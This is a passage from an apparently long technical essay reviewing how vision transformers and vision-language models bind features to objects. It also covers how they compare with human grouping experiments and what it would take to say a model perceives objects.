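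These experiments are strong evidence that a network can retain bindings even when its summary embedding gives a poor result, but weaker evidence that it actively joins features. In the SigLIP test, the target was 14 pixels wide, the same as a patch, so its colour and shape were in the same few patches from the start. A network could pass by preserving what each patch contained. To attribute antlers to the pale deer and not the dark one, it would have to relate patches much further apart.

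### Occlusion and the ranking of models

Huang and colleagues also varied how much objects hid one another by changing the camera height in computer-generated scenes of coloured solids from a dataset called CLEVR. Raising the camera through five heights reduced the overlap from heavy to slight. The share of binding information, beyond the features themselves, that they could decode from DINOv2-Large rose steadily with camera height, from 45.0% to 58.7%. But in one of the low-camera scenes, a red cube covers a grey cube almost completely. The lower share at low camera heights could therefore come partly from objects being barely visible, rather than from the model assigning features to the wrong object.

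They then compared three encoders on artificial pictures and on photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people annotated objects and their attributes. The scores are again shares of binding information beyond the features:

| Encoder | Colours and shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
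| CLIP, 224-pixel input | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel input | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

CLIP with the larger input comes first on three of the four datasets, whereas DINOv2 did clearly better than CLIP when Li and colleagues tested whether patches belonged to the same object. Huang and colleagues gave the probes only the summary token and an average of the patches, both in this comparison and in the occlusion test, so the ranking shows which encoder's bindings are best preserved after pooling. The order could be different for the full set of patches, so the two results don't establish that DINOv2 groups patches better and CLIP binds features better. Several of the gaps are also small, and the percentages for photographs depend on an assumption that objects occur independently of one another.

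### Errors in models that describe images

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, make mistakes that look like failures of binding. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tasks from psychology. In one task, the model had to say whether a picture contained a target. When the target was the only green object among red ones, all four models were always right, even with 50 other objects. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer quickly.

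Campbell and colleagues trace binding errors to how the models represent objects. A system with a separate code for every combination of eight colours and eight shapes would need 64 codes, and it would easily tell a red square from a blue one. A system with one code per feature needs only 16 and can represent new combinations, but it must also keep track of which features go together. They argue that binding errors suggest a model has learned reusable features.

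A more direct test used "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixed up their features might report a yellow X. When the models had to list every object in a picture, their errors increased with the number of triplets. This fits the theory well, but the error score also included omissions and other mistakes. Pictures with more triplets also tend to have fewer distinct colours and shapes, which could itself make the objects harder to tell apart.

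The counting results fit less well. The models were usually accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate beyond that, and they did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape. If every object is a red circle, mixing up their colours or shapes can't cause an error, so those errors must come from failing to keep the individual objects apart. This is closer to the identical twins problem than to the red square problem.

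In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v reported all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs shared one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100% either way, so even in 2024 not every model had trouble when the pairs shared an image.

All four of those models are now old. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-1.5 on the search and counting tasks. These are small open models, not the strongest available in 2026. During search, Qwen2.5-VL directed most of its attention to objects that shared a feature with the target. The BunchCount results cover more recent large models, but they don't separate binding errors from other causes of miscounting.

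Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of each model to answer directly and another to list the coordinates, colour and shape of each object first. For the search task, they trained the models on pictures with a single target. Both versions of Qwen2.5-VL then found single targets almost perfectly. Having several targets should have made the task easier, but only the version that listed objects still did well, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut.

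In the counting test, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the models on at most ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The direct version of Qwen2.5-VL fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the version that lists objects continued to do well. The researchers conclude that pointing to objects in turn eliminates binding errors. The counting result is weak support for this, because a model trained only on answers up to ten may never answer "12", however well it separates the objects. The version that lists objects also numbers them as it goes, so it can copy the last number as its answer.

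Experiments on Molmo, another model trained to point, give better evidence that pointing changes what happens inside a model. Molmo's attention moved from object to object as it wrote the coordinates. When the attention for one object was replaced with the attention for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates instead. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where a small set of attention heads had most of the influence.

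### Positions that keep objects apart

A model could keep an object's features together without pointing by using the object's position as a label. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found evidence of this in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and asked it to describe the remaining object. Just before the model answered, its middle layers mainly represented that object's position, and its later layers represented the object's colour and shape. They call the position information a "position ID".

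To find the heads responsible, they used pictures with two objects and copied the output of individual heads from one picture to another. Suppose the caption has already mentioned the red square and the model is about to describe the blue circle. If the copied output comes from a picture in which the objects are swapped, it should point to the wrong side of the original picture, and the model should output "red" again. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. A different set, mostly in layers 21 to 27, retrieved the features at the chosen position.

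The next experiment swapped the position IDs themselves. For two positions A and B, Assouel and colleagues averaged over many pictures the difference between the keys of patches at B and at A:

*D* = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added *D* to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. Suppose A is on the left and holds the red square, and B is on the right and holds the blue circle. When someone asks for the colour of the square, the model should look up "left", but after the swap the blue circle's patches carry the key for "left", so the answer should be "blue". In pictures with four objects, the swap worked 93% to 99% of the time when they made it in layers 21 to 28, and much less often in earlier layers. Because *D* was an average over many objects, it can't have carried the features of any particular one. The result is good causal evidence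 that the model finds features by position in these pictures.

The position IDs were weaker when objects shared features, and the model made more mistakes in those cases. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair the IDs by replacing the model's internal state at layer 18 with its average state for pictures that had more distinct objects and the missing object in the same place.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after replacement |
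|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak position IDs seem to cause some of the errors. It also supplied the missing object's correct position, which is a large part of what the task requires. The other half of the loss remained, which suggests either that the model also has trouble reading the features at the right place or that an average is a poor substitute for a clear position ID.

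The experiments used one model, and every object filled a block of four patches on a regular grid. Position is a much less reliable label in the photograph of the two deer, because the dark deer's head and hindquarters are on opposite sides of the pale deer and their average position could fall on the pale deer.

### Colour and shape in same-different judgments

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers compare objects. They fine-tuned models to classify whether two objects had the same colour and shape. In a harder task, the models had to determine whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

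When CLIP was used to classify two objects in a picture as the same or different, patches first attended mainly to other patches within their own object. Around the sixth of the model's 12 layers, they began to attend to the other object. In the early layers, the embeddings encoded colour and shape in separate sets of directions. Lepori and colleagues could replace an object's colour component with that of an object in another picture and change the answer from "different" to "same" without disturbing the shape. From layer 5 onwards, such changes no longer had the expected effect, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.

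This shows that the early layers store colour and shape separately for each object, which is what a system with reusable features needs. But neither task requires the model to bind colour to shape. Two objects match if only one colour and one shape are present, which the model can check from a list of features. The red square with the blue circle and the blue square with the red circle would both count as "different". In the harder task, the model has to assign a colour to the right pair, but not to the right object within the pair. Each object also fitted exactly into one patch or a block of four, so the model could use position to keep the objects' features apart, as in Qwen2-VL.

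The organisation into stages seemed to help. On the simpler task, a transformer without earlier training reached 76.5%. It reached 94.6% with an extra training goal that separated colour from shape, and 93.9% with one that encouraged attention within objects before between them. On the harder task, it stayed at chance (50.1%) without the extra goals and needed both to reach 94.1%.

### Slots

Another approach is to build separate containers for objects into the network. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version. The network has a fixed number of vectors, called slots. The slots are interchangeable at the start, so any slot can come to represent any object. Slots resemble the "object files" that some psychologists have proposed.

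In ordinary attention, each query divides 100% of its attention among the patches, so two queries can both concentrate on the same patch. Slot attention divides each patch among the slots instead. As *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) sets out, the slots then compete for the picture over several rounds:

1. Each slot produces a query and each patch produces a key, and the network multiplies them to get a score.
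2. For each patch, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100% across the slots.
3. Each slot takes a weighted average of the patches' values, using its shares as weights.
4. A small network updates the slot with this average, and the next round begins.

Suppose a patch on the red square scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A gets *e*² ÷ (*e*² + 1), or 88% of the patch, and slot B gets 12%. Slot A's average now contains more of the red square, so its score with the same patch might rise to 4 in the next round, which would give it 98%. If slot B gets most of the blue circle's patches, slot A's vector contains red and square, and slot B's contains blue and circle. Swapping the colours in the picture would change both vectors, so the slots would distinguish the two scenes.

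The network usually learns by reconstructing the picture from its slots. On real photographs, this works better if it reconstructs the features of a pretrained model instead of pixels. *QASA* (2026) traces this approach to a system called DINOSAUR. Neither kind of reconstruction specifies what an object is, so the number of slots strongly affects how the network divides the picture. With two slots, it might put both deer in one and the meadow in the other. With three, it could give each deer its own slot, and with eight it might separate the antlers or divide the grass. *MetaSlot* (2025) and *QASA* both try to avoid fixing the number in advance, but any method that adapts it still needs a rule for when to use another slot.

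### Whether networks need slots

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks need dedicated mechanisms for forming objects and keeping them separate. Campbell and colleagues found the errors one would expect if this is true, and they suggest slots as a possible remedy. They note that slot-based methods had greatly improved visual reasoning in earlier work, but that nobody had yet used them at the scale of vision-language models.

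The evidence from DINOv2 and Qwen2-VL counts against a strong form of this view. Neither model has slots, yet DINOv2's patches preserve nearly all the combinations in artificial pictures, and Qwen2-VL learned to use positions as labels. Slots could still be useful, since Qwen2-VL's labels became weaker in exactly the pictures where objects shared features. But slots don't guarantee correct binding. Huang and colleagues argue that slot-based models group regions well but often struggle to assign complex attributes, such as texture, to the right object.

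In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask whether strong segmentation models have made slots unnecessary. A segmentation model could cut out each object, and an ordinary encoder could then process the pieces one at a time. The vector for the red square would contain nothing from the blue circle, and there would be one vector per mask. GPT-4v did better when each pair of objects had its own image, which suggests that this approach would prevent many errors.

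Encoding each masked object separately seems a good solution when the task is to describe objects that are easy to outline. It is less complete when the answer depends on how objects relate, because the system must then recombine the separate descriptions and the location each came from. The method also depends entirely on the masks. If a mask assigned the pale deer's antlers to the dark deer, the encoder might accurately describe the image it received, a dark deer with antlers, and the description would still be wrong about the original scene.

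## Comparisons with human grouping

In the photograph of the two deer, an annotator's outline assigns any two patches on the pale deer to the same object, whether they are side by side on its flank or at opposite ends of its body. People usually get both cases right, but they take longer when the patches are far apart. Comparing a model with people, unlike comparing it with outlines, can therefore test whether its embeddings reflect how hard each grouping is.

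### The two-dot task

Adeli and colleagues measured how long 72 students took to group parts of photographs from COCO. Each student looked at a dot in the centre of the screen while a second dot appeared 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). A second later, the photograph appeared behind the dots. The student pressed a button to indicate whether the dots were on the same object or different objects, as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. An eye tracker ended the trial if the student's gaze moved more than one degree from the central dot, so nobody could trace the object with their eyes.

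Every photograph had a central object and a second object overlapping it. An algorithm chose four positions for the outer dot, one near and one far on each object. It matched the distances so that students couldn't infer the answer from distance alone. Each student saw only one of the four versions of each photograph. The final set had 255 photographs and 1,020 trials, with about 18 students per trial.

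The students were right 90% of the time overall and between 89% and 92% of the time in each of the four conditions, so it is hard to tell from their errors which groupings are difficult. Their reaction times varied more. Students answered faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when those dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, the distance between them hardly affected reaction time. One explanation is that attention starts at the central dot and spreads through the object, so it reaches a near dot sooner than a far one.

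Students also responded more slowly when the dots lay on parts with different textures, near an edge or on a narrow part of the object, and when the photograph contained several objects of one category. All of these could plausibly make grouping harder, though reaction times also include anything else that delays a response.

Students heard a tone when they made a mistake, and the researchers had removed photographs in which the intended object was ambiguous beforehand. The reaction times therefore measure how hard it is to reach the annotators' answer, not where people would draw the boundaries if nobody corrected them.

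### Accuracy and reaction times in nine models

Adeli and colleagues fed the final-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots to a small two-layer network, the readout. They trained one readout to answer "same" or "different" on about 30,000 similar trials they generated from other COCO photographs, and another to predict the students' average reaction time. ConvNeXt, in the table, is a modern convolutional network.

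| Model | Grouping accuracy (%) | Correlation with reaction times | Correlation ÷ 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer, larger dataset | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
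| Supervised transformer, smaller dataset | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, larger dataset | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, smaller dataset | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. DINOv3 scored slightly higher than the students, but its readout was trained on 30,000 labelled trials, while the students had 32 practice trials and couldn't move their eyes. As with the same-object probes, much of the models' accuracy may also come from telling object categories apart, and Adeli and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for same-category pairs.

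They conclude that the DINO models are the most human-like, with MAE between them and the supervised models. That is true of DINOv2 and DINOv3, but MAE beat the original DINO on both measures. Neither MAE nor the original DINO had a large training set, so more data may explain part of the later DINO models' lead. The training method also seems to matter, since MAE and the original DINO both did better than the supervised transformer that has the same basic architecture and was trained on the smaller dataset.

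These are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, here of the trials from fastest to slowest. To find out how much of the variation was noise, Adeli and colleagues repeatedly split the students into two halves and correlated the halves' average reaction times. The mean correlation, which they call the noise ceiling, was 0.42. DINOv3 reached 0.348, or 83% of the ceiling.

This makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Each half has only about nine students per trial, so both averages are noisy, which lowers the correlation between them. A model that exactly predicted the true average difficulty of every trial would add no noise of its own, so it should reach a correlation of about √0.42, or 0.65, if the noise in the two halves is independent. DINOv3's correlation is just over half of that. The models rank in the same order on either scale.

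DINOv3's predictions also correlated with reaction times within each of the four conditions, at 0.32 to 0.43, so they captured more than students' faster answers on same-object trials, which alone could produce a positive correlation. It is less clear whether the predictions would hold for new photographs, because Adeli and colleagues describe holding out 10% of the trials, not 10% of the photographs. Each photograph supplies four trials with the same central dot, so the readout may partly have learned which photographs get slow responses.

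### Scoring objects with affinity maps

To find out why some models predict people better, Adeli and colleagues scored the embeddings directly, without a readout. They made an affinity map for the patch under the central dot and chose a similarity cut-off. They then calculated

true positive rate = (patches on the object above the cut-off) ÷ (all patches on the object)

false positive rate = (patches outside the object above the cut-off) ÷ (all patches outside it)

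If the object covers 200 of 1,000 patches, and 150 patches on it and 40 outside it exceed the cut-off, the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the cut-off traces an ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. For a single photograph, the AUC is the chance that a random patch on the object resembles the central patch more than a random patch outside the object does.

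In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues analyzed the same experiment using a similar score, calculated from the attention queries and the patch under the outer dot. DINOv2 scored 0.877, MAE 0.850 and DINO 0.800, while a convolutional network trained on labels scored 0.611.

A model can get a high AUC without separating neighbouring objects. Suppose the central object covers 200 patches, its neighbour 100 and the background 700. A model that perfectly separated both objects from the background, but couldn't distinguish them from each other at all, would still score (700 + 50) ÷ 800, or about 0.94. The two-dot task detects this failure better because half of its trials have a dot on the neighbour.

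Across the nine models in the 2026 study, the AUC had a Spearman correlation of 0.950 with how well each model predicted reaction times. Two rankings of nine models would have this correlation if, for example, they differed only by swaps within three separate pairs of neighbours. A linear readout gave 0.917, so the extra power of the two-layer readout can't account for the relationship.

Several of the nine models are related, so they don't count as nine independent pieces of evidence. Three belong to the DINO family, a fourth learned from DINOv3, and the supervised models form two closely related pairs. The models with high AUCs also tend to differ from the others in training method and data, and either difference might improve the predictions for reasons unrelated to affinity.

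### Changing a model's Gram matrix

Adeli and colleagues therefore changed the similarities between patches and measured what happened. They took the four supervised models and trained the last block of each further on ImageNet classification, with an added penalty if its Gram matrix differed from DINOv3's:

loss = classification loss + 10 × average of (*G* − *G*₃)²

Here *G* is the model's Gram matrix and *G*₃ is DINOv3's for the same picture. If the similarity between a deer's head and hindquarters is 0.8 in DINOv3 and 0.3 in the supervised model, that pair adds 0.25 to the sum, which is then divided by the number of pairs. The factor of 10 keeps the two parts of the loss about equal in size.

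Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points in the four models, and their AUCs rose too. On reaction times, the two transformers both rose from 0.59 of the noise ceiling, one to 0.72 and the other to 0.70. The convolutional models gained less on all three measures.

This is considerably better evidence than the correlation across models. It compares each network with an altered copy of itself, so differences in architecture and original training data can't explain the gain. Better classification can't explain it either, because copies given the same further training without the penalty were equally accurate on ImageNet. As another control, the researchers trained the two transformers to match DINOv3's summary token instead of its Gram matrix. Their scores on reaction times stayed at 0.59 and 0.58, so the gain depends on what the models learn from DINOv3.

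The control does not rule out that the Gram penalty may have helped because it passed on far more detail about the picture, since a Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of patches and a summary token is a single vector. Matching DINOv3's patch embeddings directly might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that DINOv3's patch similarities help a model predict how people group, but not whether similarity of class, texture or location is responsible.

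### Making the same mistakes as people

Another way to compare models with people is to check whether they fail on the same pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, from small encoders to large commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In their main comparison, the models chose one of 16 categories for the object in each of 80 black silhouettes. Ten people had named the same silhouettes in an earlier study.

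For each picture, let *m* be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the share of people who are right. Error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is the average of *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) over all pictures. It measures how often the model and a random person are both right or both wrong. The other term, *c*_exp, is the agreement one would expect from their overall accuracies alone.

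Suppose four silhouettes are named correctly by shares of 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of people, an average of 0.6. Two models each name two of the silhouettes correctly, so *c*_exp is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 for both.

| Model | Pictures it gets right | *c*_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the two that people find easiest | (1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.85 | 0.7 |
| B | the easiest and the hardest | (1 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.45 | −0.1 |

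The models are equally accurate, but only model A finds the same pictures hard as people do.

In the real test, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, who scored 71.9%. Only four of these reached the average consistency between two people (κ = 0.489). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency (0.589), followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.5% against 77.5%), but its κ was only 0.319.

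Both comparisons use averages over people who differed a lot. The ten people's accuracies ranged from 59% to 84%, and only GPT-5.4-Pro, at 85.1%, scored above that range. The consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell short of the average consistency by only 0.007, a negligible difference with 80 pictures. The count of four is therefore unreliable, though the result that accuracy and human-like errors often do not go together is solid.

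Athreya and Malladi present the silhouettes as a test of closure, the Gestalt tendency to complete a broken outline, but a filled silhouette has no gaps and is already separated from its background. The other three tasks concern similarity: choosing the odd one out of three colours, counting the colours in a scatter plot, and choosing the odd one out of three objects. None of the four tasks requires a model to divide a scene into regions.

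The results also depend heavily on the task. Model rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. MAE, which predicted reaction times better than DINO did in the two-dot study, named just 38.8% of the silhouettes correctly and had one of the lowest error consistencies, 0.188. So a model can be fairly human-like at grouping patches but poor at naming shapes.

### Joining fragments into a contour

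Some tasks need grouping before recognition can succeed. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into either short line segments or dots with no direction. They showed the line-segment pictures to 25 people and the dot pictures to another 25. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then chose one of 12 categories for the object. The researchers varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fitted along the outline without overlapping.

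People still recognised about half of the objects with 35% of the fragments. In the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results for all the fragmented pictures, human accuracy rose from about 21% with the fewest fragments to 83% with the most. The 1,038 models also had trained readouts, because most of those tested without one scored near chance (8.3%). Pretrained models with readouts did as well as people when there were very few fragments to join, but gained much less from additional fragments, with accuracy rising only from about 25% to 44%.

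Comparing accuracy on objects made of segments with accuracy on objects made of dots tests whether a model uses direction. The "integration bias" is the accuracy for segments minus the accuracy for dots, in percentage points. People had a clear bias towards segments, and the models had a smaller one on average. Models trained on more images tended to have a larger bias (*r* = 0.594) and higher overall accuracy (*r* = 0.814). GPT-4o came close to human performance without a trained readout.

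Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is a failure to integrate contours, and that large datasets can teach them to do it. The conclusion about datasets seems plausible, although models trained on huge datasets also differ from others in other ways. The conclusion about contours is harder to support with a correlation between integration bias and accuracy, because the two measures aren't independent. A model near chance on both kinds of picture can't have a large bias, whatever the reason for its poor performance.

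The researchers also trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on both ordinary and fragmented pictures. It acquired an integration bias and relied more on shape than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to use shape, but it became slightly worse at recognising full-colour photographs. Training can therefore produce the bias without any special architecture, though large models may have acquired theirs in a different way.

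### What a match in behaviour can show about mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers infer far too much from models' success at predicting human responses. They note that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways. They contrast prediction-based experiments, which score a model on a varied set of images, with controlled experiments, which change one property of the images and measure the effect.

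Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs to which they had added small patches of pixels that indicated the category, and the network learned to use the patches instead of the objects. They compared the network with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques by measuring how different each system's responses were to every pair of images and correlating the two sets of differences. When the positions of the patches mirrored the way the cortex separated the categories, this network matched the cortex about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

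The same could happen with reaction times. DINOv3's readout receives 1,536 numbers per trial, and the photographs differ at once in texture, object size, category and clutter. The readout might predict a slow response because the two patches differ in texture, when the student was slow for another reason that tends to accompany such differences. DINOv3's predictions do reproduce the effects of the two properties that Adeli and colleagues controlled, including a distance effect only for dots on the same object. But this is to be expected, because the readout learned from reaction times that already contained this pattern.

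The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) sets out the case made by Bowers and colleagues in terms of severe testing. By this standard, a result supports the claim that networks see as people do only if the networks would probably have failed the test had the claim been false.

Several replies accept part of the criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often use different features from people. For example, a vision transformer relied on the grass to recognise a hare, while people relied on the hare's head. They found that this mismatch had begun to grow as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. They attribute it to training data and objectives rather than architecture, because networks became more human-like when training included maps of the features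 that people use. The Gram matrix experiment fits this view, since it also changed what a network learned without changing its architecture.

In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) reject both exaggerated claims for neural networks and the pessimism of critics. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework for psychology, in which researchers can study many phenomena together without neglecting individual ones. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) agree that neural networks will play an important part in modelling human vision, but still disagree with the commentators about how to judge whether a network resembles a person.

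Some of the evidence has also changed since 2022. Bowers and colleagues cited an error consistency of 0.17 between people and leading models on pictures reduced to their edges, and the best models now reach the human average on silhouettes. Because the two results come from different kinds of pictures, they don't measure progress directly, but they make it harder to argue that networks and people always fail on different images. They don't affect the objection about mechanism, which would apply even to a perfect score.

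The 2023 analysis of the two-dot experiment comes closer to testing a mechanism. Adeli and colleagues wrote a program that spreads attention outwards from the central dot. At each step, it averages the affinity maps of all the patches it has reached and adds connected patches whose average similarity exceeds a cut-off, which falls as the program runs. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the program takes to reach the outer dot. The method uses no readout trained on the students' responses, although the researchers tried several settings for the cut-off.

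With DINOv2's queries, the predictions had a correlation of 0.252 with the students' reaction times, lower than the trained readouts later achieved using DINOv2's embeddings. The program correctly predicted faster responses for dots on the same object, and slower ones when those dots were further apart. But it also predicted that distance would matter for dots on different objects, where it hardly affected the students' reaction times. Spreading attention by similarity may therefore be part of how people group an object, but this version doesn't explain how they decide that two dots are on different objects.

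## What it would take to attribute object perception to a model

When a deer walks behind a tree, people expect it to come out on the other side, and they take the animal that appears to be the one that went in. The same-object probes and the two-dot task don't test this, because they use single photographs. To get from grouping in a photograph to the claim that a model perceives objects, one needs an argument with several steps:

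1. Some signal in the model marks which patches go together.
2. The signal follows objects, not things that usually accompany them, such as closeness or a shared class.
3. The model uses the signal.
4. The unit that the signal picks out persists while the object moves or passes out of sight.
5. The unit carries the object's features, and the model can identify it again later.
6. Therefore, the model perceives objects.

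"Perceives" here refers to a capacity, whether or not the model has conscious experience. The philosopher Tyler Burge allows for perception that isn't conscious. A model could in principle pass every test in this argument without experiencing anything, and failing them wouldn't show that it lacks experience.

### What theories of object perception demand

Spelke's principles apply to surfaces in three-dimensional space, not to regions of an image. In one experiment, four-month-olds' responses to a partly hidden rod depended on the rod's motion in the room rather than the motion of its image. The infants sat in a chair that swung back and forth in front of a rod whose middle was hidden. When the rod stood still, its image moved across their field of view, but they reacted the same way they had reacted to other stationary rods and later looked equally at a complete rod and a broken one. When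 the rod moved with the chair, its image hardly shifted, but they looked longer at the broken rod, as if they had perceived a connected rod.

In Spelke's 1990 account, continuity follows from cohesion. If two surface points belong together only when a connected path links them the whole time, an object can't briefly stop existing or jump from one place to another. The 1994 version makes continuity a separate principle. To test it, Spelke and her colleagues showed infants an object passing behind two screens. Some infants saw it cross the gap between the screens, while others saw nothing there before an object came out from behind the second screen. Their looking times afterwards suggested that the first group had perceived one object and the second group two.

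A shadow has an outline and can move as a unit, but it breaks these rules. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that shadows blend when they meet and break apart when they pass from one surface to another. They also move with the object that casts them, often without touching it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens an "object file" for a thing it attends to. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) explain in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* that the system tracks the thing by its position and path, and stores features such as colour and shape in the file. The file can stay open while its contents change. For example, film characters may take a figure in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but they are talking about the same thing throughout. In the standard experiment, two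 shapes each briefly show a letter and then move. People name a letter faster if it reappears in the shape that showed it before, even when the shapes have swapped places.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity to stimuli by the perceptual constancies, the capacities to represent the same size, shape or colour while the stimulation changes. As a deer walks away, its image shrinks, but people still see it as the same size. Burge holds that perceiving something as a body also requires the ability to follow it as a bounded whole over time. Self-distillation rewards a network for producing similar outputs from a close view and a wide view of the same deer. This does not necessarily train constancy, because the network could produce similar outputs by discarding size altogether. A network with size constancy would distinguish a nearby fawn from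 a distant adult even when their images are equally tall.

Peters and Kriegeskorte ask how far a representation depends on current input. The early stages, in which people group features and fill in the hidden parts of objects, are "tethered" to the image on the retina and change whenever the eyes move. Object files are "untethered" because they can persist through a period when the object sends no signal. Peters and Kriegeskorte concluded that the convolutional networks of the time had no concept of an object and represented things as stuff. Vision transformers can relate distant patches better because they use attention, but each of DINOv2's patch embeddings is still tied to a position in one image.

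A model that processes only still images could meet some of these demands:

| Demand | Theory | Could a still-image model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate surfaces that lie at different depths | Spelke | Yes, if it can infer depth from the picture |
| Join surfaces that move together | Spelke | Only by predicting how they would move |
| Follow one connected path through time | Spelke | No |
| Complete the hidden part of an object | Peters and Kriegeskorte | Yes |
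| Represent the same size at different distances | Burge | Yes, by comparing objects or pictures |
| Follow a body as a bounded whole | Burge | No |
| Update a record of an object as it moves | Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs | No |
| Represent an object that is fully out of sight | Peters and Kriegeskorte | No |

A researcher can run a still-image model on each frame of a video and match similar patches, as Caron and colleagues did with DINO. In that case, the link between frames comes from the matching procedure.

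### Whether there is a signal and what it follows

The first premise may be too easy to satisfy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's embeddings contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result about binding information in images. A powerful probe's success might therefore reveal nothing about the model.

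The best reply is that the same-object probe compares only two embeddings at a time, and *Objects as Addresses* separated individual objects without training a probe. The premise is fairly secure if "signal" means something a simple comparison can detect.

Showing that the signal follows objects is harder. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* concludes that the same-object signal consists of local coherence plus a weaker component that tracks class. If the signal contains nothing else, the probe is combining two correlates of objects. The pasted zebras are the best counterexample, because one of DINOv2's attention heads distinguished the identical copies, but the probe may not use the same information as that head. The premise is therefore plausible for particular heads but much less secure for the signal that makes the probe accurate.

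### Information, use and misrepresentation

A tree's rings contain information about past droughts, but the tree doesn't consult them to find out about the weather. Much the same could be true of information in a model's activations. Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for deciding when a language model's activations represent a property of its input. Applied to the same-object signal, they are:

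- Information: the activations carry information about whether two patches lie on the same object.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, be wrong about the two patches.

Probes mainly test the information criterion. The evidence that models use this information is weaker, since it rests largely on Li and colleagues' ablation, which may also have scrambled information about location.

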